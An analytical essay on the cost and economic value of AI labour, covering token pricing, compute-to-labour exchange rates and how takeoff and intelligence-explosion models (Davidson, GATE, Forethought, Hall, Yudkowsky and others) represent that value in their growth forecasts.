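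An agent rereads its earlier work as it goes, which adds to the cost of long jobs. If each step adds the same amount of text and the agent reads all the text so far at every step, n steps require reading n(n + 1)/2 times that amount, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the reading. In an average run, the RE-Bench agents read about 29 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and wrote only half a million.

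Developers can avoid most of this expense by caching, or storing text the model has already processed. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written, and only $0.20 per million read from the cache. At those prices, a run the size of RE-Bench's would cost $252 without caching and about $26 if nearly all the input were read from the cache. Cost estimates that ignore caching can be about ten times too high.

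The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen very fast. By caseymilkweed's figures, GPT-4-quality output went from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years, a 400-fold drop, or at least 20-fold a year. But a model of that quality could do little of the work in these tests, and the price of a finished job can change quite differently from the price of tokens.

Fable 5.2 completes more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1, and its tokens are 20% cheaper. If the two models use the same number of tokens per attempt, the cost of a completed project fell by about 65%.

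OpenAI also cut its token prices by 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or cheaper kinds of token. On GDPval v2 it wrote 22% fewer tokens, which together with the price cut made its output about 38% cheaper, a much smaller saving than on Agents' Last Exam.

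Prices also vary widely between companies at any one time. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam by 5.5 percentage points at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, where extra spending may improve results only slightly, so the cost gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Still, a modeller who needs one value for c can easily be off by several times by choosing the wrong product.

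The best available AI work can also get more expensive even as work of any given quality gets cheaper. Fable 5 needed three times the budget of other models on the Remote Labor Index because its tokens cost more. Anthropic later released Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

### Half an hour on an H100

To estimate how much AI labour the world's chips could supply, a modeller needs a rate for converting chip time into human labour, which a cost in dollars doesn't provide. On tasks that models can already do, caseymilkweed equates half an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, with about one hour of expert human labour.

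In METR's tests, AI models did 13 hours' worth of human work for about $80 at the developers' listed prices, or about $6.15 per human hour. Renting an H100 chip from Amazon cost roughly $12 an hour, so having AI do an hour's worth of human work cost about as much as renting the chip for half an hour.

The rental price is the least certain number here. Zhu gives $2 to $5 an hour for an H100 in 2024, and about $1.50 on long contracts. At a lower rent, the same $6.15 pays for more chip time, so the exchange rate gets worse. The choice of tasks also matters, since the RE-Bench runs cost $15.40 per hour rather than $6.15.

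| H100-hours per hour of human work | Rent of $12 | Rent of $5 | Rent of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks ($6.15 per human hour) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| RE-Bench ($15.40 per human hour) | 1.3 | 3.1 | 7.7 |

The published figure is the most favourable in the table. All six figures assume that the whole listed price pays for chips, but it also has to cover the developer's staff, past training and profit. If only half of the price pays for chips, every figure halves. Counting failed attempts raises the figures. At a success rate of 41.3%, half an hour becomes 1.2 hours.

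Zhu assumes 0.5 to 2 H100-hours per hour of senior knowledge work, and only 0.05 for a small model on a simple subtask. The agreement with caseymilkweed is mildly reassuring, but Zhu assumed this range for an illustrative calculation and did not measure it. These data support an estimate no more precise than about 0.25 to 8 H100-hours per hour of work.

caseymilkweed used the half-hour figure to estimate how many workers the world's chips could replace. At the end of 2024 there were about 4 million H100s or their equivalent, enough for 8 million hours of human work every hour. Compared with a billion knowledge workers, that's a little under 1%, even if AI could do all their tasks and every chip did nothing else.

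This comparison does not account for working hours. A chip can run for 8,760 hours a year, while a person works about 2,000. Counted in hours per year, the same chips would supply 3.5% of the world's knowledge work. At 7.7 H100-hours per human hour, they would supply about 0.2%. The conclusion that chips were scarce in 2025 holds at either end of the range.

The forecast based on it is much less reliable. caseymilkweed expected the share to reach 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027 if inference (running trained models) kept getting at least ten times cheaper every year. But if the share starts at 0.2% rather than 3.5%, it takes about 1.2 years longer to reach 100% if costs fall tenfold a year, and about two and a half years longer if they fall threefold.

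The exchange rate matters to a company that owns chips, because it determines how many copies the company can run and therefore k, the hardware price of one more copy. A firm that buys AI work at the listed price is unaffected, because it pays about $6 per human hour whatever the chip rents for.

### Level and growth in these data

For the kind of freelance work in the Remote Labor Index, w is about $22 per hour of human work replaced, and for software engineers it is several times that. Running the AI mostly costs between $6 and $15 an hour before the cost of checking its work, and this depends heavily on how often the system fails. Net value is therefore already high for work that AI does reliably but roughly zero or negative for much of the rest, so a single average would be misleading.

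Growth is harder to estimate from the scores. The sixteenfold rise on the index can't be used as a value of γ, because the score started near zero and can't exceed 100%. From 41.3%, it can rise by a factor of only 2.4. A higher score also means that AI can do more kinds of jobs and wastes less money on failures, not that an hour's work has a higher price.

The pace of improvement is uneven too. On the index, the score rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with the next release, Fable 5.2. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), however, analysed more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas, though it covered only text-based tasks.

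Falling compute costs add little to net value when the AI already costs far less than a person. If a person costs $143.61 an hour and the AI costs $6.15, making compute free would raise net value by only 4.5%. The effect on hardware is larger. If better algorithms let each chip run ten times as many copies, k falls to a tenth, and v/k in the bookkeeping example rises from 0.8 to at least 8. This increase requires customers to have enough work for all the new copies at the old price.

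A benchmark total is a poor substitute for a wage, because it is the price of a fixed list of projects that clients have already bought and doesn't measure demand for more of them. If the projects that Fable 5.2 completed were of average price, they would be worth about $59,000, close to the bookkeeper's $60,000, but the bookkeeper earns that every year. The prices also go out of date. Most of the projects are up to five years old, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours.

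Company revenue is money that customers actually pay each year, but it depends on how many people subscribe and how far competition pushes prices down. If Anthropic halved its prices and sold three times as much work, its revenue would rise by half, while the cost of hiring people to do an hour of that work would stay the same.

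## How takeoff models represent the value of AI labour

None of the models below takes w, the yearly cost of having people do one copy's work, as an input. One weights tasks by their value in 2020, another starts from the price of an AI worker, and several leave out money. A forecaster with a figure such as $60,000 a year or $22 an hour could not use it in most of these models.

### Tasks weighted by their value in 2020

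Davidson defines takeoff as the period in which the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate rises from 20% to 100%. He weights tasks by their value in 2020, so if employers spent twice as much on accounting as on translation that year, automating accounting counts for twice as much. A task is considered automatable once organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and once there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it.

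These shares are converted into money using wages. World GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to workers, so AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson used the same conversion to estimate a starting point. Automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, and the whole AI market in 2023 was worth at most $100 billion, so AI had presumably automated less than 1% of tasks.

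Davidson calculated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He had little evidence to go on. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of about 100 times, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested a gap closer to 100,000 times.

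The speed is the growth rate of

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

In a rough calculation where only people do the research, this product grows about 3.2-fold a year and takes 8 years to grow 10,000-fold. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, the same growth takes 12 years, or about 5 if AI helps with the research. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

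In the model, if AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further if AI does its own tasks in unlimited amounts, but a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks caps the increase. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks would therefore raise output between two- and eightfold. The full model also includes machines and equipment, which lower this maximum.

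The value of AI labour affects investment only once, when AI can automate 6% of tasks and the world "wakes up" to its potential. Spending on chip research, which had been growing by 4% a year, then starts growing by 17%, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. After that threshold, investment in AI can rise with GDP, but it doesn't respond to what AI systems earn. Davidson called these investment rules "hacky assumptions" and listed the lack of investor incentives among the model's limitations. The seven inputs that he found most important for takeoff speed don't include a wage. The most important is the compute needed for full automation, followed by the 10,000-fold gap.

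Some of those inputs now look out of date. The estimate of the compute needed for full automation came from Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged that the framework's premises had held up impressively well but that its conclusion was twenty years too late. Davidson's median date for full automation, 2043, was already ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date. He also tried a much lower compute requirement, which moved his median date to 2034 and cut the median takeoff to 1.7 years. If the main estimate of required compute was too high, the takeoff of about three years was probably too long as well.

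Software has also improved faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed its efficiency would double every two and a half years until the world recognises AI's potential. At that rate, software alone would take 33 years to provide a 10,000-fold gain. More recent estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold improvement a year. At METR's rate of fivefold a year, software alone would provide the same gain in under six years.

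Estimates differ slightly between versions of the same model. The online documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Later modellers have mostly kept Davidson's idea of a compute gap and replaced the rest of his model.

### The trouble with old wages

Weighting tasks by what they were worth in 2020 causes a problem once AI starts doing them, because automation changes what they are worth.

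Suppose AI takes over tasks that made up 20% of the value of work in 2020. It does a hundred times as much of each task as people used to, and the people who did them move to other jobs. Under Davidson's simple rule for combining tasks, total output rises by 85%, but the automated tasks become so plentiful that their share of spending falls from 20% to under 3%.

If work is initially worth $50 trillion a year, the fixed weights put the value of the automated tasks at $10 trillion. After automation, buyers would pay about $2.5 trillion for those tasks, and total output would rise by about $42 trillion. The $10 trillion figure therefore overstates AI revenue by a factor of about four and understates the benefit by a similar factor.

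Updating the weights every year creates a different problem. In this example, AI's measured share of the economy's work would drop from 20% to 3% while it was doing a hundred times more of that work. AI could take over new tasks every year and its share might still barely move.

Fixed weights at least give a measure that stays the same from year to year, which Davidson needed to mark the start and end of takeoff. His model calculates GDP separately, and he pointed out that automated tasks would receive a shrinking share of it. The objection therefore has little effect on the model's dates, but it matters a great deal if someone reads "20% of tasks" as 20% of the wage bill and uses that figure in a revenue forecast.

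New kinds of work are harder to represent. Davidson acknowledged that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, and a job that didn't exist in 2020 has a weight of zero, however many people do it by 2030.

### The price of a replacement worker

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate.

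The cost estimate assumes that the human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, and that a dollar's worth of AI hardware could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. Dividing the first yearly figure by the second gives $15,000 of hardware per worker. This number corresponds to k, the hardware price, in the bookkeeping example. It is for a hypothetical system whose software is as efficient as the brain, so it is not comparable to the measured costs of current AI systems.

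In the model, AI and human workers are interchangeable:

output = productivity × workers^0.7 × capital^0.3

new AI workers per year = savings spent on AI ÷ cost of one AI worker

The rest of the economy's savings buys other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. Using figures for the US workforce and capital stock, Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000.

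At $15,000 per worker, the economy has to save about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. At $30,000, it would have to save 32%, and at $60,000, more than half.

The condition contains no wage because the production equation determines what a worker is worth. That value falls over time. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or $424,000 of capital per worker. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, it is most profitable to buy them until capital per worker drops to about $6,400. With so little equipment, an extra worker would add only about 28% as much output as one does now. Growth still reaches 30% because the workers are so cheap, which means a large fall in the value of AI labour need not stop a takeoff driven by reinvestment.

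The result is sensitive to how long the hardware lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that yearly depreciation was far below 30%. If AI hardware depreciates by 20% a year, as in the bookkeeping example, and other capital doesn't depreciate, the model's equations give growth of about 18% rather than 30%. Delays of a few years between saving and the arrival of new AI workers made much less difference in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations.

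They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation, shortages of land or energy, and slow automation could all prevent growth on this scale.

### Investment that responds to returns

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition applies once AI can replace workers in every kind of work. Epoch AI's simulation *GATE* also covers the years before that, and the investment it simulates depends on what AI is expected to produce.

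It borrows Davidson's compute gap. The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so with a gap of 10,000, every tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. For each automated task,

digital workers = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed to match one person.

Harder tasks need more compute per digital worker. Prices affect only the starting point, since the modellers chose the initial share of automated tasks so that simulated spending on compute matches actual spending. After that, the simulation has no prices and doesn't calculate wages or interest rates.

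An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. The planner aims to maximise consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. An extra digital worker is therefore worth whatever it adds to consumption, now and later. That amount keeps changing as AI spreads, because an extra worker adds very little to a task that AI already does in abundance.

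Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth in the simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year once AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. The ceiling rule explains why growth speeds up so early. With the simulation's default settings, the exponent is about 2.5 instead of Davidson's 3, so automating 30% of tasks can raise the economy's total labour input up to 2.5-fold. If that happens within a few years, yearly growth has to be very high.

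The investment results are even more extreme. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, when the largest commitments were around $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explained this using the world's total wage bill, although the model doesn't contain wages. People earn about $50 trillion a year for their work, and full automation would capture much of that, so bringing automation forward by even one year could justify trillions in spending. Davidson used the same $50 trillion figure to value his 20% milestone.

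Actual AI investment in 2025 was far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho considered the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they tried to make the simulation more realistic. They reduced the returns to research, made investors unsure whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and stopped displaced workers from moving to other jobs. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year once 40% of tasks were automated. The first two together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. They couldn't say which missing factor was mainly responsible for the gap.

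Competition is a good candidate. The planner counts the whole benefit of AI labour, but a real company invests based on the part it can keep, which was $2 out of $33 in the example of the $60 job. The simulation has no competing firms, and Potlogea and Ho's first change reduces only the returns to research, so that change doesn't test what happens when sellers of AI labour undercut each other.

*GATE* is also unsuited to modelling a takeoff that happens inside AI companies. Potlogea and Ho noted that software efficiency in the model could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. *GATE* is best read as showing how investment, automation and growth reinforce each other, and Epoch AI advises against treating its output as precise predictions.

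### Revenue that pays for compute

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that is long but has a simple structure:

a + e × b > 1

Here a is the strength of the software loop, and e is the elasticity of output or revenue with respect to AI capability. The last term, b, is how strongly extra compute and data raise capability, through both bigger training runs and more research. The formula assumes that when output rises by 1%, purchases of compute and data also rise by 1%.

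If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9 (made-up values), software alone can't sustain acceleration. With earnings included, progress accelerates if e exceeds 0.44, meaning that a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by more than 0.44%.

For a single firm, e depends on revenue, so e is zero if a better AI system does twice as much useful work but competition halves its price. But a single firm, unlike a whole economy, can buy more chips without pushing up their price very much.

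The model also separates the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that customers pay for. AI might become excellent at optimising algorithms, where changes are easy to check, but improve much more slowly at jobs where success is hard to verify. For practical purposes, Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capability by its economic value, which makes output proportional to broad capability.

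Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out the general mathematics behind this condition in their 2026 paper. They set up a table, or matrix, in which each entry gives the percentage by which 1% more of one input speeds up the accumulation of another. Growth accelerates by itself if the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that combines the strength of all the loops, is above 1. For example:

| 1% more of this input | speeds up software progress by | speeds up growth of the compute stock by |
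|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Compute | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The software loop (0.6) and the compute loop (0.4) would each be too weak to produce acceleration on their own. But each also feeds the other, and the eigenvalue of the whole table is 1.01, which is just enough for acceleration. Someone who tested the loops separately would wrongly conclude that acceleration was impossible.

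Cunningham and colleagues describe software and economic loops but have so far quantified only the software loop, partly for simplicity and partly because the economic loops are slower.

### Counting researchers instead of dollars

Other modellers leave out the economy and ask only how much research AI can do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from AI that can do every task in AI research. Existing chips could run many more of these automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In the model, hardware stays fixed, and progress speeds up if software efficiency has been growing faster than the research effort behind it.

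Forethought concluded that efficiency probably grows faster, and that AI could become far more capable within months on the same chips. Limited compute restricts the number of experiments, and training a new system can take months, but Forethought saw plausible ways around both of these main obstacles.

This calculation also depends partly on prices. Forethought assumed that software efficiency doubles about every six months, halfway between two estimates. The slower estimate, eight months, came from the compute needed to train language models. The faster one, about four months, came from the number of tokens a dollar buys, which also rises when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner profits. A price war that halved the price of tokens would therefore count as a doubling of efficiency. Forethought acknowledged that, for this reason, the estimate was probably too fast.

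METR measures AI's contribution as a research speed-up. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, human researchers concentrate on the rest and finish them 1/(1 − f) times as fast. In January 2026, METR put f at between 25% and 50%, which gives a speed-up of 1.3 to 2. At 99%, the speed-up would be 100. This is the ceiling rule with an exponent of 1, because METR assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. At 90% automation, METR's rule gives a factor of 10 and Davidson's gives a maximum of 1,000, so the choice of exponent can change the result far more than any plausible error in a wage.

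The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly capability turns into automation. Compute is an input that grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The model doesn't include who pays for the chips or where the money comes from, so if AI companies' revenue collapsed in 2027, a forecaster would have to lower the compute figures by hand.

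The barest version is Ord's product of compute and efficiency. With compute fixed, efficiency improves at a rate proportional to

efficiency^(1 + λ − β),

where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up research and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. Ord points out that this is really a labour explosion. The AI workforce grows without limit, but nothing in the equation makes any worker more intelligent.

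He also includes the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes and which the smooth equations leave out. If each round takes three months, there are only four rounds in a year, so progress over that year is finite however large the gains from each round. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. The same applies to a loop that runs through money, where a round includes selling the work, ordering chips and installing them.

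#### Why more workers can't replace better ones

Measuring AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency treats all of it as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI gets out of each chip) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

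Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute to run 900 AI researchers. Tadepalli's formula, with his estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, gives the following research output.

| AI researchers | Share of tasks AI can do | Output, in human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50% | 420 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 540 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 590 |
| 900 | 90% | 1,000 |

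When AI can do half of the tasks, ten times as many AI researchers raise output by less than a third, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 50% to 90% more than doubles output without adding any AI researchers. After that, more capability doesn't help, because 100 people and 900 AI researchers can't do the work of more than 1,000. The laboratory then needs greater efficiency, which lets the same chips do the work of more researchers.

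Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort produces 3.45 doublings of capability, measured by how much research would be possible with unlimited AI labour, and 1.07 doublings of efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the figure for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations.

Adding up wages has the same weakness as adding up researchers. Ten AI systems that each do work worth $100,000 a year have a combined wage-equivalent value of $1 million a year, but they may be useless for the job of one scientist who earns $1 million a year.

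### The five approaches side by side

| Model | What stands for the value of AI labour | Fixed or changing | What it drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The 2020 value of the tasks AI can do | Fixed | The start and end of takeoff, and the jump in investment |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | The output an extra worker adds, compared with a cost of $15,000 | The cost is fixed, but the added output falls as AI workers multiply | Growth of the AI workforce and the economy |
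| *GATE* | The extra consumption that digital workers make possible | Changes throughout | Investment in chips, research and other capital |
| Cunningham and colleagues; Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | The percentage rise in output or revenue when capability rises by 1% | Can change, but has to be estimated from outside the model | Purchases of compute and data |
| Forethought, METR, Ord, Tadepalli | Nothing in money; they count researchers or a research speed-up | No value to change | The speed of AI research |

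The models' results would change in different ways if everything workers produce suddenly became twice as valuable while AI's abilities and costs stayed the same. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the growth rate would double, apart from the effect of depreciation. Epoch AI's planner would have more to invest and a bigger reward for investing it. Davidson's task shares and the researcher-counting models wouldn't change. Cunningham and colleagues' condition wouldn't change either, because after a one-off doubling of revenue, the next gain in capability would still raise revenue by the same percentage. But an AI company whose revenue doubled would have twice as much money to spend on chips.

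## Does the starting value or its growth matter more?

A company whose AI system earns more can buy more chips, but it could also take the system off paid work and have it improve itself. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall compared these choices for a single AI as capable as a person. He concluded that it would improve much faster by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year than by rewriting its own code, which some people feared would make it vastly more intelligent overnight.

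### Why an AI might take a job

Hall started with how fast people were already improving AI. He estimated that about 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers and that 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science, which makes 30,000 people. He assumed that they were improving AI at the rate of Moore's Law, the long-running tendency of chips to double in power about every 18 months, or grow by about 60% a year. Dividing 60% by 30,000 gives an improvement of 0.002% a year per researcher.

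An AI with the ability of one such researcher would take about 35,000 years to double its ability by working full time to improve itself. If it worked as an accountant instead, the hardware it could buy with a year's salary would double every 18 months, even if it did no research.

Hall also thought it unrealistic for an AI to work on itself full time. An AI has to pay for power, space and equipment like any other business, so the most it can reinvest is its profit margin, which he put at 10%. That was still 1,000 times the share of its resources that society put into improving AI. If a laboratory paid all the AI's bills, the AI could spend all its time on itself, but only with the laboratory's limited equipment. Hall said the conclusion holds even if the AI reinvests everything and only 300 researchers are needed to keep up the pace of Moore's Law. One researcher would then add 0.2% a year,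 still a tiny fraction of 60%.

Being good at designing chips wouldn't change the answer, because the AI could sell that skill and buy whatever it was worse at making. It also couldn't just wait until it had grown large enough to do all its own research. Once AI labour is cheaper than human labour, many more minds will work on computing everywhere, so Intel's chips and other products on the market will improve faster too, even if the AI gets better at building its own.

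Hall also tried to put an upper limit on the speed of improvement. Suppose the 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their job, resign, and use their salaries to rent servers for 30,000 copies of it. The servers get cheaper at the rate of Moore's Law, and the copies improve their own software equally fast. The amount of work they can do grows 3.3-fold a year, so after ten years they do the work of about 5 billion people.

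That total is sensitive to how the growth compounds. Hall's figures fit hardware growth of 60% a year compounded continuously, which means a doubling every 14 months. With a doubling every 18 months, the same calculation gives about 310 million.

A more serious problem is that Hall keeps progress at the same speed throughout the decade while the research workforce grows more than 100,000-fold. By his figure for one researcher's productivity, the 100,000 researcher-equivalents at the end of the first year should improve software more than three times as fast as the first 30,000 did. A constant speed makes sense only if improvements get harder to find as quickly as the workforce grows. Hall expected bottlenecks and diminishing returns but didn't show that they would be this strong, so his estimate isn't really an upper limit.

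### When better thinking outruns trade

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI could get very large returns from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He was mainly answering the economist Robin Hanson, but his argument also applies to Hall's accountant.

Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the owner can keep reinvesting the gains, the second is better, because 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI should therefore prefer small, quick improvements to its code over waiting years for a new chip factory. Renting more computing time falls between the two.

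This works only while the improvements keep coming. At 0.1% an hour, a 100-fold improvement takes 192 days. If the AI runs out of improvements after 90 days, it will be only about nine times better and would have done better with the slow investment. Yudkowsky accepted that gains from code changes would eventually reach a limit, but he expected the AI to be far more capable than people by then.

He used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show why the time between rounds matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released without delay had given the same 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A loop that runs through code may avoid most of the long delay that salaries and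 hardware orders add to each round.

When Hall's essay came out, Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a link to his earlier post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). In one of its examples, a saver has $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the savings grow by 4% a year. The savings follow the same equation as the bookkeeping company, with s at 0.8, v/k at 0.05 and no wear.

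Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers who design chips are themselves simulations running on those chips. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half, and all later doublings fit into the first three years. He didn't think this was realistic, and pointed out that a bottleneck in chip technology would still delay the engineers.

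He tells the two processes apart by imagining a windfall. If the saver receives another $100,000, the yearly interest doubles, but the savings still grow by 4% a year. But if the simulated engineers receive chips six doublings ahead of their own, their growth rate rises 64-fold. Hall's accountant is like the saver, except that hardware also keeps getting cheaper.

Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would need to earn money to support itself. Humanity applies much less brainpower to any one scientific problem than you'd expect from its population, since most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend years at school and have to explain their ideas to one another in words. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as it needed to compete. Hanson would usually ask why AI systems wouldn't have to spend most of their effort supporting themselves, as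 people do, and why competition among them wouldn't push down their pay. In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that one project is well ahead of the others and so faces little competition.

Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether improvements spread. If AI systems are similar enough to share code, the inventor of an improvement can make more money by selling it to everyone than by keeping it. Then no single system gets far ahead, and Hall's advice to trade is sound. If every project's code is different and secret, projects can buy little from each other, and a lead of a few days could become decisive. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second outcome, though the success of open-source chess programs had made him take the first more seriously.

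Even if Hall is right about a lone AI, takeoff could still be fast. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that a community of AI systems that trade with one another could improve rapidly as a group and leave people behind.

Recent evidence doesn't settle how large the returns are. Tadepalli's range of estimates includes both a loop that fizzles out and one that accelerates. Hall argued that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their work. They didn't in 2009, but they now have coding agents, which weakens this part of his case.

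### Adding growth to the reinvestment model

In the bookkeeping example, the number of copies grows at the rate s × v/k − δ. If v/k stays constant, the starting level of net value determines the growth rate throughout, so a higher starting level makes every doubling faster.

Now let v/k rise continuously at the rate γ. If v₀ is net value at the start, the growth rate after t years is

s × (v₀/k) × e^(γt) − δ

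and adding up this growth from the start to year t gives

ln(N/N₀) = (s × v₀/k) × (e^(γt) − 1)/γ − δt.

Here N₀ is the starting number of copies, e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0.69 for a doubling and 6.9 for a 1,000-fold increase. When γ is close to zero, (e^(γt) − 1)/γ is close to t, so the formula is close to ordinary exponential growth.

Doubling v₀ has the same effect on the growth rate as a head start of ln 2/γ years. If net value doubles every year, the head start is one year, and if it rises by 10% a year, the head start is about seven years. A high starting value is therefore worth the most when growth is slow. (The head start applies only to the growth rate. The company doesn't also get the copies it would have bought during those years.)

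#### A high start against fast growth

Suppose two companies each pay $50,000 for the hardware to run one copy of an AI system, reinvest half of the net value their copies produce, and lose 20% of their hardware a year. The first runs System A, which nets $100,000 a year per copy and never improves. The second runs System B, which starts at $25,000 but doubles its net value every year. The table shows the factor by which each company's number of copies has grown.

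| After | A | B | B if its growth stops after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 11 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 years | 25 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 5 years | 55 | 26,000 | 22 |

B's net value catches up with A's after two years, but by then A has bought far more hardware. B overtakes A after about 3.4 years, when both have grown about 15-fold. B reaches 1,000-fold growth after 4.5 years and A after 8.6.

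If B stops improving after two years, the two systems grow at the same rate from then on, so B never catches up. It needs 9.8 years to grow 1,000-fold. If B keeps improving for six months longer, it overtakes A after about four and a half years. The result depends heavily on how long B keeps improving, which is much harder to estimate than how fast it is improving now.

B's later figures are also hard to believe. When it reaches 1,000-fold growth, either each copy has to net about $566,000 a year on hardware that still costs $50,000, or the hardware has to have become much cheaper. Both cases require enough customers for 1,000 times as many copies and enough chips to run them.

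#### Which number to estimate

A forecaster can double each input in turn to see which error would matter more. The next table does this for system B and for the bookkeeping company, whose net value of $40,000 a copy rises by 10% a year. With its growth rate doubled, B's net value quadruples every year.

| Case | Years to double | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping company | 2.7 | 12.0 |
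| Twice the starting value | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Twice the growth rate | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| System B | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Twice the starting value | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Twice the growth rate | 1.3 | 2.7 |

For the bookkeeping company, doubling the starting value helps more than doubling the growth rate, even over a 1,000-fold increase. For system B, the starting value matters slightly more for the first doubling, and the growth rate matters much more after that. So the growth rate matters more in the long run only if growth is fast as well as lasting.

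There may be little time for growth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that takeoff takes 1.5 years at full speed, from AI that can replace a company's coders to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In that time, system A would grow 3.3-fold and system B only 1.4-fold, so the starting value matters much more than growth over that period.

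Even A would grow more slowly than the compute used to train AI models, which has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or eightfold every 1.5 years. To grow that fast on its earnings alone, A would have to net about $159,000 a copy instead of $100,000. AI companies have kept up that pace partly with investors' money, which the model leaves out.

#### Starting below the threshold

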